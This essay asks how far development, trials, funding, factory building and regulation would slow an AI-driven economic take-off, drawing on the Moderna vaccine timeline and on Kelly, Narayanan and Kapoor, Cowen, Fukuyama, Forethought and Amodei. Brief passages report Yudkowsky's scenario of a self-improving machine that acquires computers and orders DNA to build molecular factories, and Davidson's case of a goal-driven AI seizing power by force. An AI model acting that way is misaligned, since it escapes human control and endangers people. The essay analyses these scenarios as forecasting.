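# The gap between invention and realisation, and how far it would slow a technological take-off

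## From an invention to its effect on the economy

A new technology raises output only after somebody has paid for its development, tested it, built the plant to make it and got it to its users. If machines suddenly multiplied the rate of invention, the economy would therefore change more slowly than the stock of inventions grew. Economists and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much more slowly. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a good first example because its design took very little time and the dates of the later steps are public.

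On 11 January 2020 the Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. According to Moderna (2020), its researchers and a team at the US National Institutes of Health finalised the sequence of a vaccine against it two days later. The vaccine's active ingredient is messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein, so finalising the sequence settles most of the design.

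| Date | Event | Days after the finished design |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and the government team finish the design | 0 |
| 7 February 2020 | Moderna completes the first batch for human trials | 25 |
| 16 March 2020 | The first trial participant receives a dose | 63 |
| 18 May 2020 | Moderna reports antibodies in the first eight participants | 126 |
| 30 November 2020 | Moderna reports 94% efficacy in a trial of 30,000 people | 322 |
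| 18 December 2020 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises emergency use | 340 |
| 21 July 2021 | Pfizer and BioNTech reach about one billion doses shipped | 555 |

The last row is for a different product, the Pfizer-BioNTech mRNA vaccine, and its figure comes from BioNTech (2021). If the count starts with the release of the virus's sequence, design took two of the 557 days, less than half of one per cent.

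Human trials took 259 of the 340 days before authorisation, counted from the first injection to the efficacy result. The FDA authorised the vaccine 18 days after that result. From then on, production limited how quickly the vaccine could be supplied. Moderna's president testified in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (Hoge, 2021) that the company had delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of 2020 and over 45 million by late February. One of the constraints he named was filling vials, a step far removed from molecular biology. Moderna's remedy was to put more doses in each vial, up to 15.

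The two days make the invention look faster than it was, though. According to Hoge, Moderna had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015, had raised over $5 billion in ten years, and had spent years on the fatty particle that carries the mRNA into cells. By Moderna's own count, it had run nine clinical trials of mRNA vaccines, with more than 2,000 volunteers. *RNA Vaccines*, a review article, adds that the designers knew from earlier work on MERS, a related disease, which viral protein to use and how to stabilise it. So one could just as well say that the invention took a decade and that the last two days adapted it to a new virus. The case still shows how long the remaining steps take once the design is ready, and a sudden surge of invention would bring many technologies to that stage at once.

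It also shows those steps under unusually good conditions, with governments paying and everyone in a hurry. Vaccine development normally takes several years, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Joe, Segireddy and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*, worked on speeding up the production method behind the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a harmless virus instead of mRNA. They estimate that manufacturers could supply 10,000 trial doses within 60 days of receiving a sequence and begin large-scale release 35 days later. The estimate rests on laboratory runs of three litres or less and covers only manufacturing. Much of the time saved comes from spending money earlier, because the estimate assumes that plant, staff and materials are ready and that manufacturers start each step before the test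 results from the last one are in, at the risk of having to throw a batch away.

### Terms and stages

An *invention* is a new design, method or finding that somebody has shown to work in principle. *Realisation* is everything between an invention and its economic effect: development, testing, funding, construction, approval and spread. On a strict reading of the first definition, 13 January is too early a date for the Moderna invention, because nobody had yet shown that the molecule worked. The date of the antibody results, 18 May, would be safer. Even counting from then, realisation took more than three quarters of the 555 days.

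The path from one end to the other has roughly eight stages:

1. Idea. Somebody sees what might work. For the vaccine this was the choice of the protein on the virus's surface as the target.
2. Prototype. A first example exists. Moderna had one when it finished its first clinical batch.
3. Demonstration. Tests show whether the thing does its job, first in principle and later under real conditions. The boundary between invention and realisation runs through this stage.
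4. Funding. The sums become much larger. A US government agency committed up to $483 million to Moderna's vaccine in April 2020 and up to $471.6 million more in July.
5. Plant. Somebody has to build or convert production lines and secure supplies, which in this case included custom-made plastic bags to line the tanks.
6. Approval. A regulator, or in other industries a planning authority or an insurer, gives permission.
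7. First sale. Moderna signed its supply contract with the US government in August and began delivery in December.
8. Wide use. Most of those who could benefit have the product.

Many inventions stop at the fourth stage. Scientific American's *How to Unlock Life-Changing Technologies Now Waiting in the Labs* gives the example of miniature robots that could clear plaque from arteries, and asks who will pay for such inventions now that large corporate laboratories have turned to near-term products.

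The stages need not happen in order. Moderna began building its Massachusetts plant in 2016 and signed up manufacturing partners in May and June 2020, before it had any proof that the vaccine protected people. Investors usually wait for such proof, because a failed trial would leave them with a plant and no product to make in it. Public funding covered part of that risk. A delay that looks technical may therefore reflect who is willing to risk losing money, and how much.

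The *backlog* is the stock of inventions and ideas that exist but are not yet in use. Some people think it is enormous. The World Economic Forum's *There's a surplus of ideas that will never reach you, the consumer* (2017) claims that owners license or commercialise just 5% of active US patents and that most companies use less than a quarter of the inventions they own. But unused patents are weak evidence of neglected value, because many cover things nobody would want at any price.

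*Realisation capacity* is the number of inventions that an economy or a firm can put into use in a year. Suppose a country produces 100 worthwhile inventions a year and can realise 40. If machines raise its output to 1,000 inventions a year and nothing else changes, the country still realises 40, and its backlog grows by 960 a year instead of 60. It could still gain from the extra inventions by choosing a more valuable 40 from the larger set, or by using some of them to raise its realisation capacity.

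*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its first users to most of those who could use it. The *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place, so each invention has a separate lag for each place. Adoption lags have usually run to years or decades, but those for the mRNA vaccines were short by comparison. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine had reached more than 100 countries or territories by July 2021. That month, the two companies were still signing a letter of intent with a Cape Town firm to fill vials for the African Union.

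### Good's argument and the idea of a surge

A *take-off* is a period in which technology changes far faster than before. The idea that machines might cause one goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1966) opened his essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine.

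Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, those could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. People often drop this condition when they quote Good, but Vernor Vinge kept it in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

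Most objections to the argument concern the improvement loop. The forum post *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* gives two. Later discoveries may be harder than earlier ones, so each round of improvement yields less. Progress in AI also needs many components, such as search, computation and storage, any of which may fail to speed up.

The gap between designing a better machine and building it matters more here, because Good's premise covers only design. If each generation of machines needs a new chip plant, self-improvement can go no faster than the plants are built. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recognised this, and his fastest scenario avoids the wait. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron releases. If the return on reinvested thinking is low, progress fizzles out. If it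 is slightly above one, AI raises economic growth gradually, and he cites a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson that the doubling time of world output would fall to between a month and a year. If it is high, the machine improves itself at once by rewriting its software or acquiring more existing computers. It then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver in 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Whether or not the biology is plausible, the scenario makes the strong assumption that a sufficiently clever machine can find a route on which every physical step takes only days.

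Recent versions are more explicit about technology in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Vinge had remarked that without superhuman minds there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This comes close to describing a backlog, though he evidently thought superhuman minds would deal with it.

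### Capability take-off and impact take-off

Writers on AI often use "take-off" for two processes. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, defines take-off speed as how quickly AI systems become dramatically more powerful and cause major changes in society. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) separates the two. Capability take-off is the improvement of AI systems as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact take-off is the transition from a significant effect on the world to a transformative one, comparable to the industrial revolution. For the economy, Davidson defines a significant effect as adding about $5 trillion a year to global output.

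Davidson thinks that a fast capability take-off makes a fast impact take-off more likely, but that either can be faster than the other. Regulation, safety worries and scarce equipment might keep very capable systems out of most of the economy, and if those obstacles eased over decades, the impact would be slow. Alternatively, more advanced systems might be easier to adopt, so the delays would shrink as capability rose and the impact would grow quickly. Davidson thinks impact is more important than capability and harder to forecast, and he warns that his impact figures leave out various possible delays.

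Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI systems that improve AI by finding better algorithms and training methods for existing chips. This process would need no new factories, but producing the inventions that came out of it, such as a battery or a drug, still would. From here on, "take-off" without qualification means the economic kind.

### The question and the four proposed brakes

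If the rate of invention rose suddenly and by a large factor, how far would realisation hold back the effect on the economy? People who expect a strong brake give four reasons:

- Firms and laboratories already have more good inventions than they can use, so additional ones would mostly join the queue.
- Every project needs money at risk for years, and the supply of such money does not grow merely because there are more things to spend it on.
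- Plants, power lines and machines take time, materials and skilled hands to build, however good the drawings are.
- Somebody has to find out which of the many candidates deserve the effort, and that means tests and decisions that have limits of their own.

Some people disagree with this, arguing either that the new inventions would themselves speed up building or that growth would come mainly from machines doing ordinary work, with invention secondary.

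The more the gap between invention and realisation slows a take-off, the more time people will have to respond. Forethought expects a compressed century to bring new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and other developments that require decisions in quick succession, many of them hard to reverse. A large slowdown would spread out at least some of these. CeSIA argues that gradual change is also safer because people can find and correct faults before systems become much more powerful, whereas they may get only one attempt if change is very fast.

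How much this gap slows a take-off also affects whether anyone would see it coming in economic statistics. A common definition, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, counts a take-off as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (The most recent doubling in Davidson's table took 19 years.) Davidson tracks how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Both measures detect a change only once it affects output, and he expects economic signs to lag behind dangerous capabilities, possibly by a long way. In his growth model, unlimited thinking by machines raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed.

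The figures would not necessarily all be late. National accounts count a plant's construction as output while the work is under way, so a rush to build would appear as investment before the plants had sold anything. Productivity would move later. A government that watched only productivity could therefore see normal figures for years, even with very capable machines and a growing backlog. If the brake were weak, the figures would move soon after the inventions were made, and the government would have less time to respond.

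AI could also change the world without first changing the economy. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks almost all of AI's economic effects until a system with its own goals takes power by force. Delays in building plants and bringing products to market would not postpone that takeover.

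## First view: realisation sets the pace

Most people who expect realisation to slow a take-off greatly accept that machines could become very clever. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that a machine smarter than any human may well exist by 2045, and that "not much" would happen the day after people recognised it.

### Kelly on thinking and experiments

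Kelly attacks a scenario much like Yudkowsky's, in which a machine gets from proteins ordered by email to self-assembling devices within days. Kelly thinks anyone who finds this plausible has confused intelligence with work. He calls this mistake "thinkism", the belief that thinking alone is enough to solve a problem.

His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To solve a problem such as ageing or fusion power, somebody has to know how the relevant part of the world behaves.
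2. For many such problems nobody has the necessary data yet, and reasoning about the existing literature cannot supply them.
3. New data come from experiments, prototypes and failures.
4. Experiments take calendar time. A cell's metabolism runs at its own speed, and particle physicists learn nothing new until somebody has built the collider.
5. Simulation is only a partial way out, because somebody has to check the simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's speed.
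6. A smarter machine speeds up the thinking and leaves these times as they are.

Therefore a smarter machine would not bring a rush of solved problems in its first day, or even in its first year.

The claim that existing data are not enough is the easiest to attack, because it holds for some problems and fails for others. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025), shares much of Kelly's scepticism, yet he counts AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a real achievement. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out, so it relied on past experiments rather than new ones. A reader of Kelly's newsletter similarly objects that biologists and astrophysicists already use "digital twins", detailed computer models of a real system. An experiment on such a model is a form of thinking, and although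 the twin still needs checking, as Kelly says, one check may replace many experiments.

Kelly also grants that a very intelligent machine would accelerate science, and he hopes it would do so significantly. How much delay his argument supports depends on the length of a research programme, which is roughly the number of experiments that have to follow one another, times the length of each, plus the thinking time in between. A programme with 20 rounds of three months in the laboratory, each followed by three months of analysis and planning, takes ten years. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, it takes five. If the machine also chooses its experiments so well that eight rounds are enough, it takes two. Kelly's premises fix the length of a laboratory round but not the number of rounds, and one would expect a cleverer researcher to need fewer because it would choose better experiments.

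The Moderna vaccine fits this pattern. Human trials filled 259 of the 340 days before authorisation, so a machine that did everything else instantly would have saved less than three months. This is good evidence for Kelly's premises but poor evidence for a long delay, since 259 days is a very short time to bring out a new medicine. His case is much better for extending human life, where a delay of decades is plausible because researchers would need many generations of animal experiments before starting on people, who live a long time. A delay that long seems much less plausible for a battery material, and a round of software testing can take minutes.

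So the argument rules out the overnight scenario and supports delays of months or years for much of biology and engineering. Kelly's premises don't establish the much larger claim that opens his essay, that nobody need worry about the Singularity in their lifetime. If something counts as an invention only once somebody has shown that it works, much of the delay he describes also comes before an invention is complete. In effect, he doubts that machines could suddenly multiply inventions at all. Anyone who assumes they could, and still expects the economy to change slowly, needs further reasons.

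### Stages that wait for one another

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to have effects on the scale of electricity and the internet, over decades. They call all three "normal" technologies, though the word is slightly misleading for changes this large. They divide the path to those effects into four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk.

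| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new AI method | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | The cost of computing; researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers turn the method into products | An AI code editor | Testing where errors are costly; know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Habits; the time people need to learn a tool's uses and risks |
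| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, norms and laws adjust | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms; reaching collective decisions |

Here "invention" means a new AI method, a narrower sense than in the previous section. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly explain how slowly AI itself will come into use. Their reasoning also applies to inventions that AI might produce, such as a drug or an engine, because each would need its own product development, adoption and diffusion, but they give less evidence for this. Their view of scientific discovery by AI is close to Kelly's. They think that advancing knowledge further will probably require experiments on people and organisations, and that societies won't let the number of these experiments grow quickly.

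The early stages also depend on the later ones, so faster early work may not even deliver more material to the later stages. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* (Second Thoughts, 2025) explains this better than the original paper does. A product depends on the method behind it, and developers discover the method's flaws by watching people use the product. On his reading, each round of progress has to wait until the previous round is in wide use.

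Newman illustrates this with a comparison from the paper. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed about three hours of training to become better at chess than any human in history, while the development of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, goes back about 20 years. Both improved by trial and error, but AlphaZero played against itself inside a computer, where losing a game does no harm. Waymo has to test its software on roads with people on them, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that safety limits how much larger each round of trials can be than the one before.

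Newman reported that Waymo's cars did not yet drive on freeways. *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* (Jacobs) soon described the first fully driverless freeway rides for the public. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 because several cars had driven into sections closed for construction, but it was returning to them by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The company found in service a fault that its earlier testing had not removed, which is how the feedback loop is supposed to work. By September the service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The first commercial rides were in Phoenix in 2020, so the spread from one city to 14 took six years.

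In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software also says that better AI alone is not enough. The company, which has logged 200 million driverless miles, has tried "end-to-end" systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, and found that they do not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios notes that strict standards would also protect Waymo's head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove the software head wrong.

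I would not put too much weight on the 20 years, though, because they mix slow invention with slow realisation.

A commenter on Newman's article objects that self-driving cars took so long because the technology was not good enough, and that teenagers learn to drive with a few tens of hours of practice. Google began its project in 2009, before modern deep learning, so its engineers spent some of that time waiting for better methods. A machine that learned as quickly as a teenager would need far fewer miles to become competent, but it would still need a great many to show that it was safe, because serious accidents are rare and measuring their rate takes a lot of driving.

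Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for predicting sepsis sold by Epic, which makes hospital software. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for instance to set insurance prices or estimate the risk of crime, and found that most still run on statistical methods that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety. Another explanation is that complicated models predict human behaviour hardly better than simple ones, in which case users of the old methods have missed little.

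They say that their argument holds however fast AI methods improve. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), explains that many of the limits lie outside the AI systems, so better design of those systems cannot remove them. They add that AI often speeds up steps that were not bottlenecks, because earlier technologies had already made them fast. The bottlenecks tend to involve regulation or coordination. US air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

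A footnote in the same guide weakens this argument. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. But self-improvement should make little difference if the limits really lie outside the machines. Newman raises a similar doubt by dividing the view into a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to keep humans in charge and not skimp on safety. The slowdown therefore depends partly on societies continuing to make that choice. Newman suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or firms that ignore the rules might choose otherwise and then outcompete the rest.

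### Cowen on slow sectors and regulators

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is optimistic about what AI models will be able to do, but expects slow change because of the rest of the economy. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) begins with William Baumol and William Bowen's "cost disease". When productivity rises fast in factories and hardly at all in schools, schools still have to pay teachers enough to keep them from leaving for better-paid work. Teaching becomes more expensive relative to goods, and people spend a larger share of their income on it. Sectors that improve slowly thus tend to become a larger part of the economy, and rapid progress elsewhere adds less to overall growth.

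In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen estimated that government, health care, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the US economy, and that it might take 30 years for organisations that use AI badly to be replaced by others. He described the sector shares as guesses. The sectors also overlap, since a state school belongs to both government and education, so half is probably too high.

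Even if the figure of one half is correct, the argument holds only if spending shifts quickly towards the slow sectors. If half of all spending goes to sectors growing at 20% a year and half to sectors growing at 2%, the whole economy grows at 11%, which is still fast. Growth falls to 3.8% only when the fast sectors have shrunk to a tenth of spending. How soon that happens depends on how readily people replace slow-sector services with fast-sector ones, a question economists study using weak-link formulas.

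Patel objected that AI could supply workers to the slow sectors too, so every barbershop could have a thousand times the staff. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a more general pattern. When one input becomes plentiful, the others limit output, and each addition of the plentiful one is worth less. He made the same point to *The Economist*, naming energy, regulation, data and "human stupidity" among the possible scarce inputs (the passage appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025).

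In his best-known example, Cowen says that if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs and the FDA goes on as before, the rate of approval will set the pace. This is partly right, but the FDA has no annual quota of approvals. It mainly requires trials, and Moderna's trials, admittedly in an emergency, took far longer than the agency's decision. With ten times as many ideas, drug developers would therefore run short of trial sites, patients and money before the FDA ran short of officials, and the first three can expand to some extent without any reform. Cowen's own estimate is less stark than his example. He told Patel that a drug that might have taken 20 years could take ten, with the same system of trials and regulation at the end.

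Cowen also draws on economists' O-ring model, in which a team's worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team. He expects that in many workplaces the worst performer will soon be the human, and that much of the machines' extra ability will then be wasted. He makes an exception for specialised calculations in which the machine doesn't have to work with people. How much this effect slows a take-off therefore depends on how long people stay in the process.

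Cowen therefore guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. He thinks people would barely notice this in any one year, but that it would transform the world over 30 or 40 years. An economy that grows at 2.5% a year instead of 2% is 16% larger after 30 years and 22% larger after 40. That is a large gain, but well short of a transformation, at least in output. Either his estimate of half a point is too low or the long-run effect is more ordinary than he suggests.

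China's growth after Deng Xiaoping's reforms is the hardest case for Cowen. Patel pointed out that the country grew at about 10% a year for decades. Cowen answered that it had started from an income of about $200 a head and is still only a middle-income country. Both facts are true, and catching up is easier than going first, because others have already made the mistakes. Still, China grew largely by adopting technologies that other countries already had. It had, in effect, an enormous backlog of technology to adopt, and the need to build factories, train workers and change institutions did not limit its growth to 2% a year.

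### Fukuyama on building things

Fukuyama is answering people who expect advanced economies to grow at 10, 15 or 20% a year. He assumes for the sake of argument that machines will become more intelligent than people in some respects, but denies that a lack of intelligence is what limits growth now, since humanity already has more of it than ever. He argues that growth depends on making physical objects, and he sees obstacles to that at several levels.

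His argument about materials is the weakest. He writes that at 10% growth, China, America and Europe would soon run out of land, water, energy and almost everything else. That would follow if each unit of output kept using as much of these as it does today, but one purpose of invention is to reduce that use. He also says that no superintelligence could ever simulate material objects well enough to replace trial and error in design. That may be true of replacing it completely, but engineers would still save a great deal of time if simulation eliminated most of the failed prototypes.

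Fukuyama's example from politics is much better. An engineer from a leading AI firm had suggested that advanced AI would bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers object to having the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs make their living by reselling water. Advanced AI might identify all these obstacles and still have no means of overcoming them. Cowen used the same example about sub-Saharan Africa when talking to Patel.

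Fukuyama also suggests that people in the technology industry expect otherwise because they are used to software, which a company can copy to millions of users at little cost. A firm that makes physical things runs into diminishing returns much sooner.

### Delayed, or permanently smaller

These writers make two claims that are easy to confuse: that new inventions take effect late, and that their effect stays smaller than one would expect from the inventions themselves.

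The gap between invention and realisation makes a take-off more gradual when its length varies from one invention to another. If every invention took exactly ten years to reach the economy, output would rise just as steeply as it would have without the gap, but ten years later. Suppose inventors produce 100 inventions in one year. If each takes ten years, all 100 arrive in the same year. If the delays are spread evenly between one year and 20, five arrive each year. A fixed realisation capacity has a similar effect, because the inventions have to queue.

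Kelly expects the benefits to come late and to differ from those people predicted, and he thinks people will recognise the Singularity only by looking back. His argument also implies that the benefits will be well spread out over time, since experiments take days in some fields and decades in others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a delay of decades and say outright that AI will affect different sectors on different timescales. They decline to predict what comes after the period they describe, and they do not say that progress will stop there. Their doubts about superintelligence do affect how large a change they expect, because they think that in many areas chance limits how well anyone can do and trained people are already near the limit. But someone could reject that part and still accept their account of the stages.

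*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but objects to the inference that AI must therefore resemble past technologies. The objection is sound, because a slow start is compatible with a very large effect later. A government that took the slow start as a sign of a small effect would prepare for the wrong outcome.

Cowen makes both claims. A drug that takes ten years to arrive is delayed, and a growth rate only half a point higher leaves the economy smaller than it would be if realisation kept up with invention, for as long as the constraints last. He seems to regard many of the constraints as temporary, since he says that approval limits new drugs until the FDA "gets its act together". Fukuyama comes closest to predicting a permanently smaller effect. He thinks explosive growth may never come, although he accepts that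 AI could bring huge gains in productivity.

A delay becomes a permanent loss when nothing ends it. Engineers long ago solved the problem of the city without a decent water system, but its residents may go another generation without the solution. The loss to the world economy is smaller, because other cities do build such systems. How much these delays slow a take-off then depends on how much of the world's output comes from places and industries where somebody with enough power to prevent change wants things to stay as they are.

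## Second view: a surge in invention also speeds up building

Kelly, Cowen and Fukuyama mostly take the speed of testing, building and approval as given. Their opponents reply that this speed depends on technology and skill, so a surge in invention would raise it. A trial needs fewer patients if the drug works very well, and a builder with better machines finishes sooner. The gap between invention and realisation would then be widest at the start of the surge and shrink afterwards.

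### The 2013 reply to Kelly

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly's essay on "thinkism", accepts that science needs experiments but disputes that they have to run at the pace people are used to. A machine could run them faster, use less material, run many at once and choose better ones. *Think Twice* cites a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds in a single cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. Those last two figures are only illustrative, but Kelly's premises don't rule out a large reduction in the number of experiments needed.

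*Think Twice* uses historical examples to argue that thinking has often been the scarce input. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight came only in 1783. The balloon is a good example, and a better one than the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about 30 bronze gears that showed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Nothing of similar complexity appeared for more than 1,400 years, but somebody had already invented the mechanism, so its failure to spread fits the first view better than the second.

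The essay's other main case is the Second World War. The essay lists radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers among the inventions of those six years, and estimates, admittedly by intuition, that innovation was three to four times faster than before the war. Several of these inventions had forerunners before 1939, so the war is better evidence about realisation than about invention. Like the COVID-19 vaccines, it suggests that realisation can go several times faster when governments fund a project and give it priority, but a surge of invention would not by itself bring that funding or priority.

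### A century in a decade

The most detailed case for the second view comes from Forethought, in the paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that predicts a century of technological progress within a few years. It argues in these steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. The research effort of AI systems, measured by how many human researchers could do the same thinking, grows at least 25-fold a year. Developers have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running the systems each year, and use it about ten times as efficiently.
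3. At some point, probably within two decades, AI effort will equal human effort.
4. From then on, total effort will grow at roughly the rate of AI effort. In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, yet effort still grows fivefold a year. That makes about ten-million-fold in ten years.
5. A century of progress in a decade requires effort to grow only about 600-fold.

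The paper's claim that AI effort grows more than 500 times faster than human effort compares percentages, 2,400% a year against 4%. The 600-fold figure in the last step comes from a standard formula in growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{0.75} A^{-2.4}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology, A is its level, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and the exponent −2.4 for ideas becoming harder to find. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology settles at growth of 1.25% a year and multiplies about 3.5 times in a century. To make progress ten times faster, effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold, because of duplication. It then has to grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over a decade, to keep up as ideas get harder to find. In total, effort has to rise roughly 620-fold.

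This argument is much stronger for invention than for output. The "technology" in the formula is total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so the formula goes directly from research to output. It accounts for realisation only through the past data used to set its exponents, which come from a period when research effort grew slowly and there was never a sudden glut of inventions waiting to be realised. Forethought says in a footnote that fixed lags of a few years would delay the century of progress in a decade but not cancel it. That is correct if every invention waits equally long. If the waits vary widely, or if the economy can realise only a limited number of inventions a year, the century of progress would take longer than a decade to arrive.

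### Thinking in place of laboratories

Research also needs equipment, technicians and waiting, and Forethought allows for this too. It splits research input into thinking, with a weight of 70%, and physical labour and equipment, with a weight of 30%, and holds the physical part fixed. By the arithmetic above, the required growth in thinking then rises from about 620-fold to about 7,000-fold. Forethought uses a round 10,000, which its conservative scenario still exceeds a thousand times over. (At this point the paper's text gives the conservative growth as ten-billion-fold, whereas its table gives ten-million-fold, but the smaller figure is enough.)

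This adjustment assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Taken literally, the formula implies that ten million times as much thinking would speed up research more than 4,000-fold at a given level of technology, even with no extra laboratories, a conclusion Kelly would reject.

Another footnote shows how much depends on the assumption. The economist Phil Trammell suggested a formula in which researchers do the most easily divided tasks first, so each additional researcher helps less and most of the remaining work is waiting for experiments. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A hundred trillion times the effort, the paper's aggressive scenario, makes it only about 25 times faster. Forethought concedes that under this formula its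 case "no longer seems clear".

MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. One of their reasons is that overall progress is an average, so it could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced fast enough. This argument works for a count of discoveries but less well for output because, as Cowen points out, sectors with rapid progress can shrink as a share of spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this in a footnote.

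### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), reaches a similar figure for biology by another route. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a project would achieve if whoever works on it were cleverer. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory that has run out of data may gain little from more intelligence. Amodei lists five factors that could be scarce in this way:

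| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | How intelligence might get round it later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories and too few collider results | Building a bigger collider sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Little help in general, though better measuring tools help in biology |
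| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials; people's habits | A better trial system; places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei agrees with Kelly that intelligence would run into all of these limits at the beginning of a surge, but disagrees about what happens afterwards.

His estimate for biology starts from the claim that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make them, that many could have come years earlier, and that they often began as small projects nobody thought promising. Most are independent of one another, so researchers could pursue many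 at once. He concludes that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. That is a speed-up of between five and 20 times, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares. He expects the same for neuroscience.

He is open to a thousand years of progress happening in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year. He argues that experiments and equipment design need a minimum number of rounds, and that each round takes time, although a great many projects can run in parallel.

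The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak because all of it comes from discoveries that succeeded. A list of successes will include many small, unpromising projects even if most such projects fail. To judge the figure, one would need to know how often they fail and whether cleverer researchers would have known which to drop.

Amodei allows about a year for the next stage, taking a drug from start to finish, if the drug works really well. The COVID-19 vaccines took nine months to approve, and he thinks they should arguably have taken about two. But two months after the first injection, Moderna had antibody results from only eight people. Approving the vaccine then would have required a regulator willing to accept such evidence or a much quicker kind of trial.

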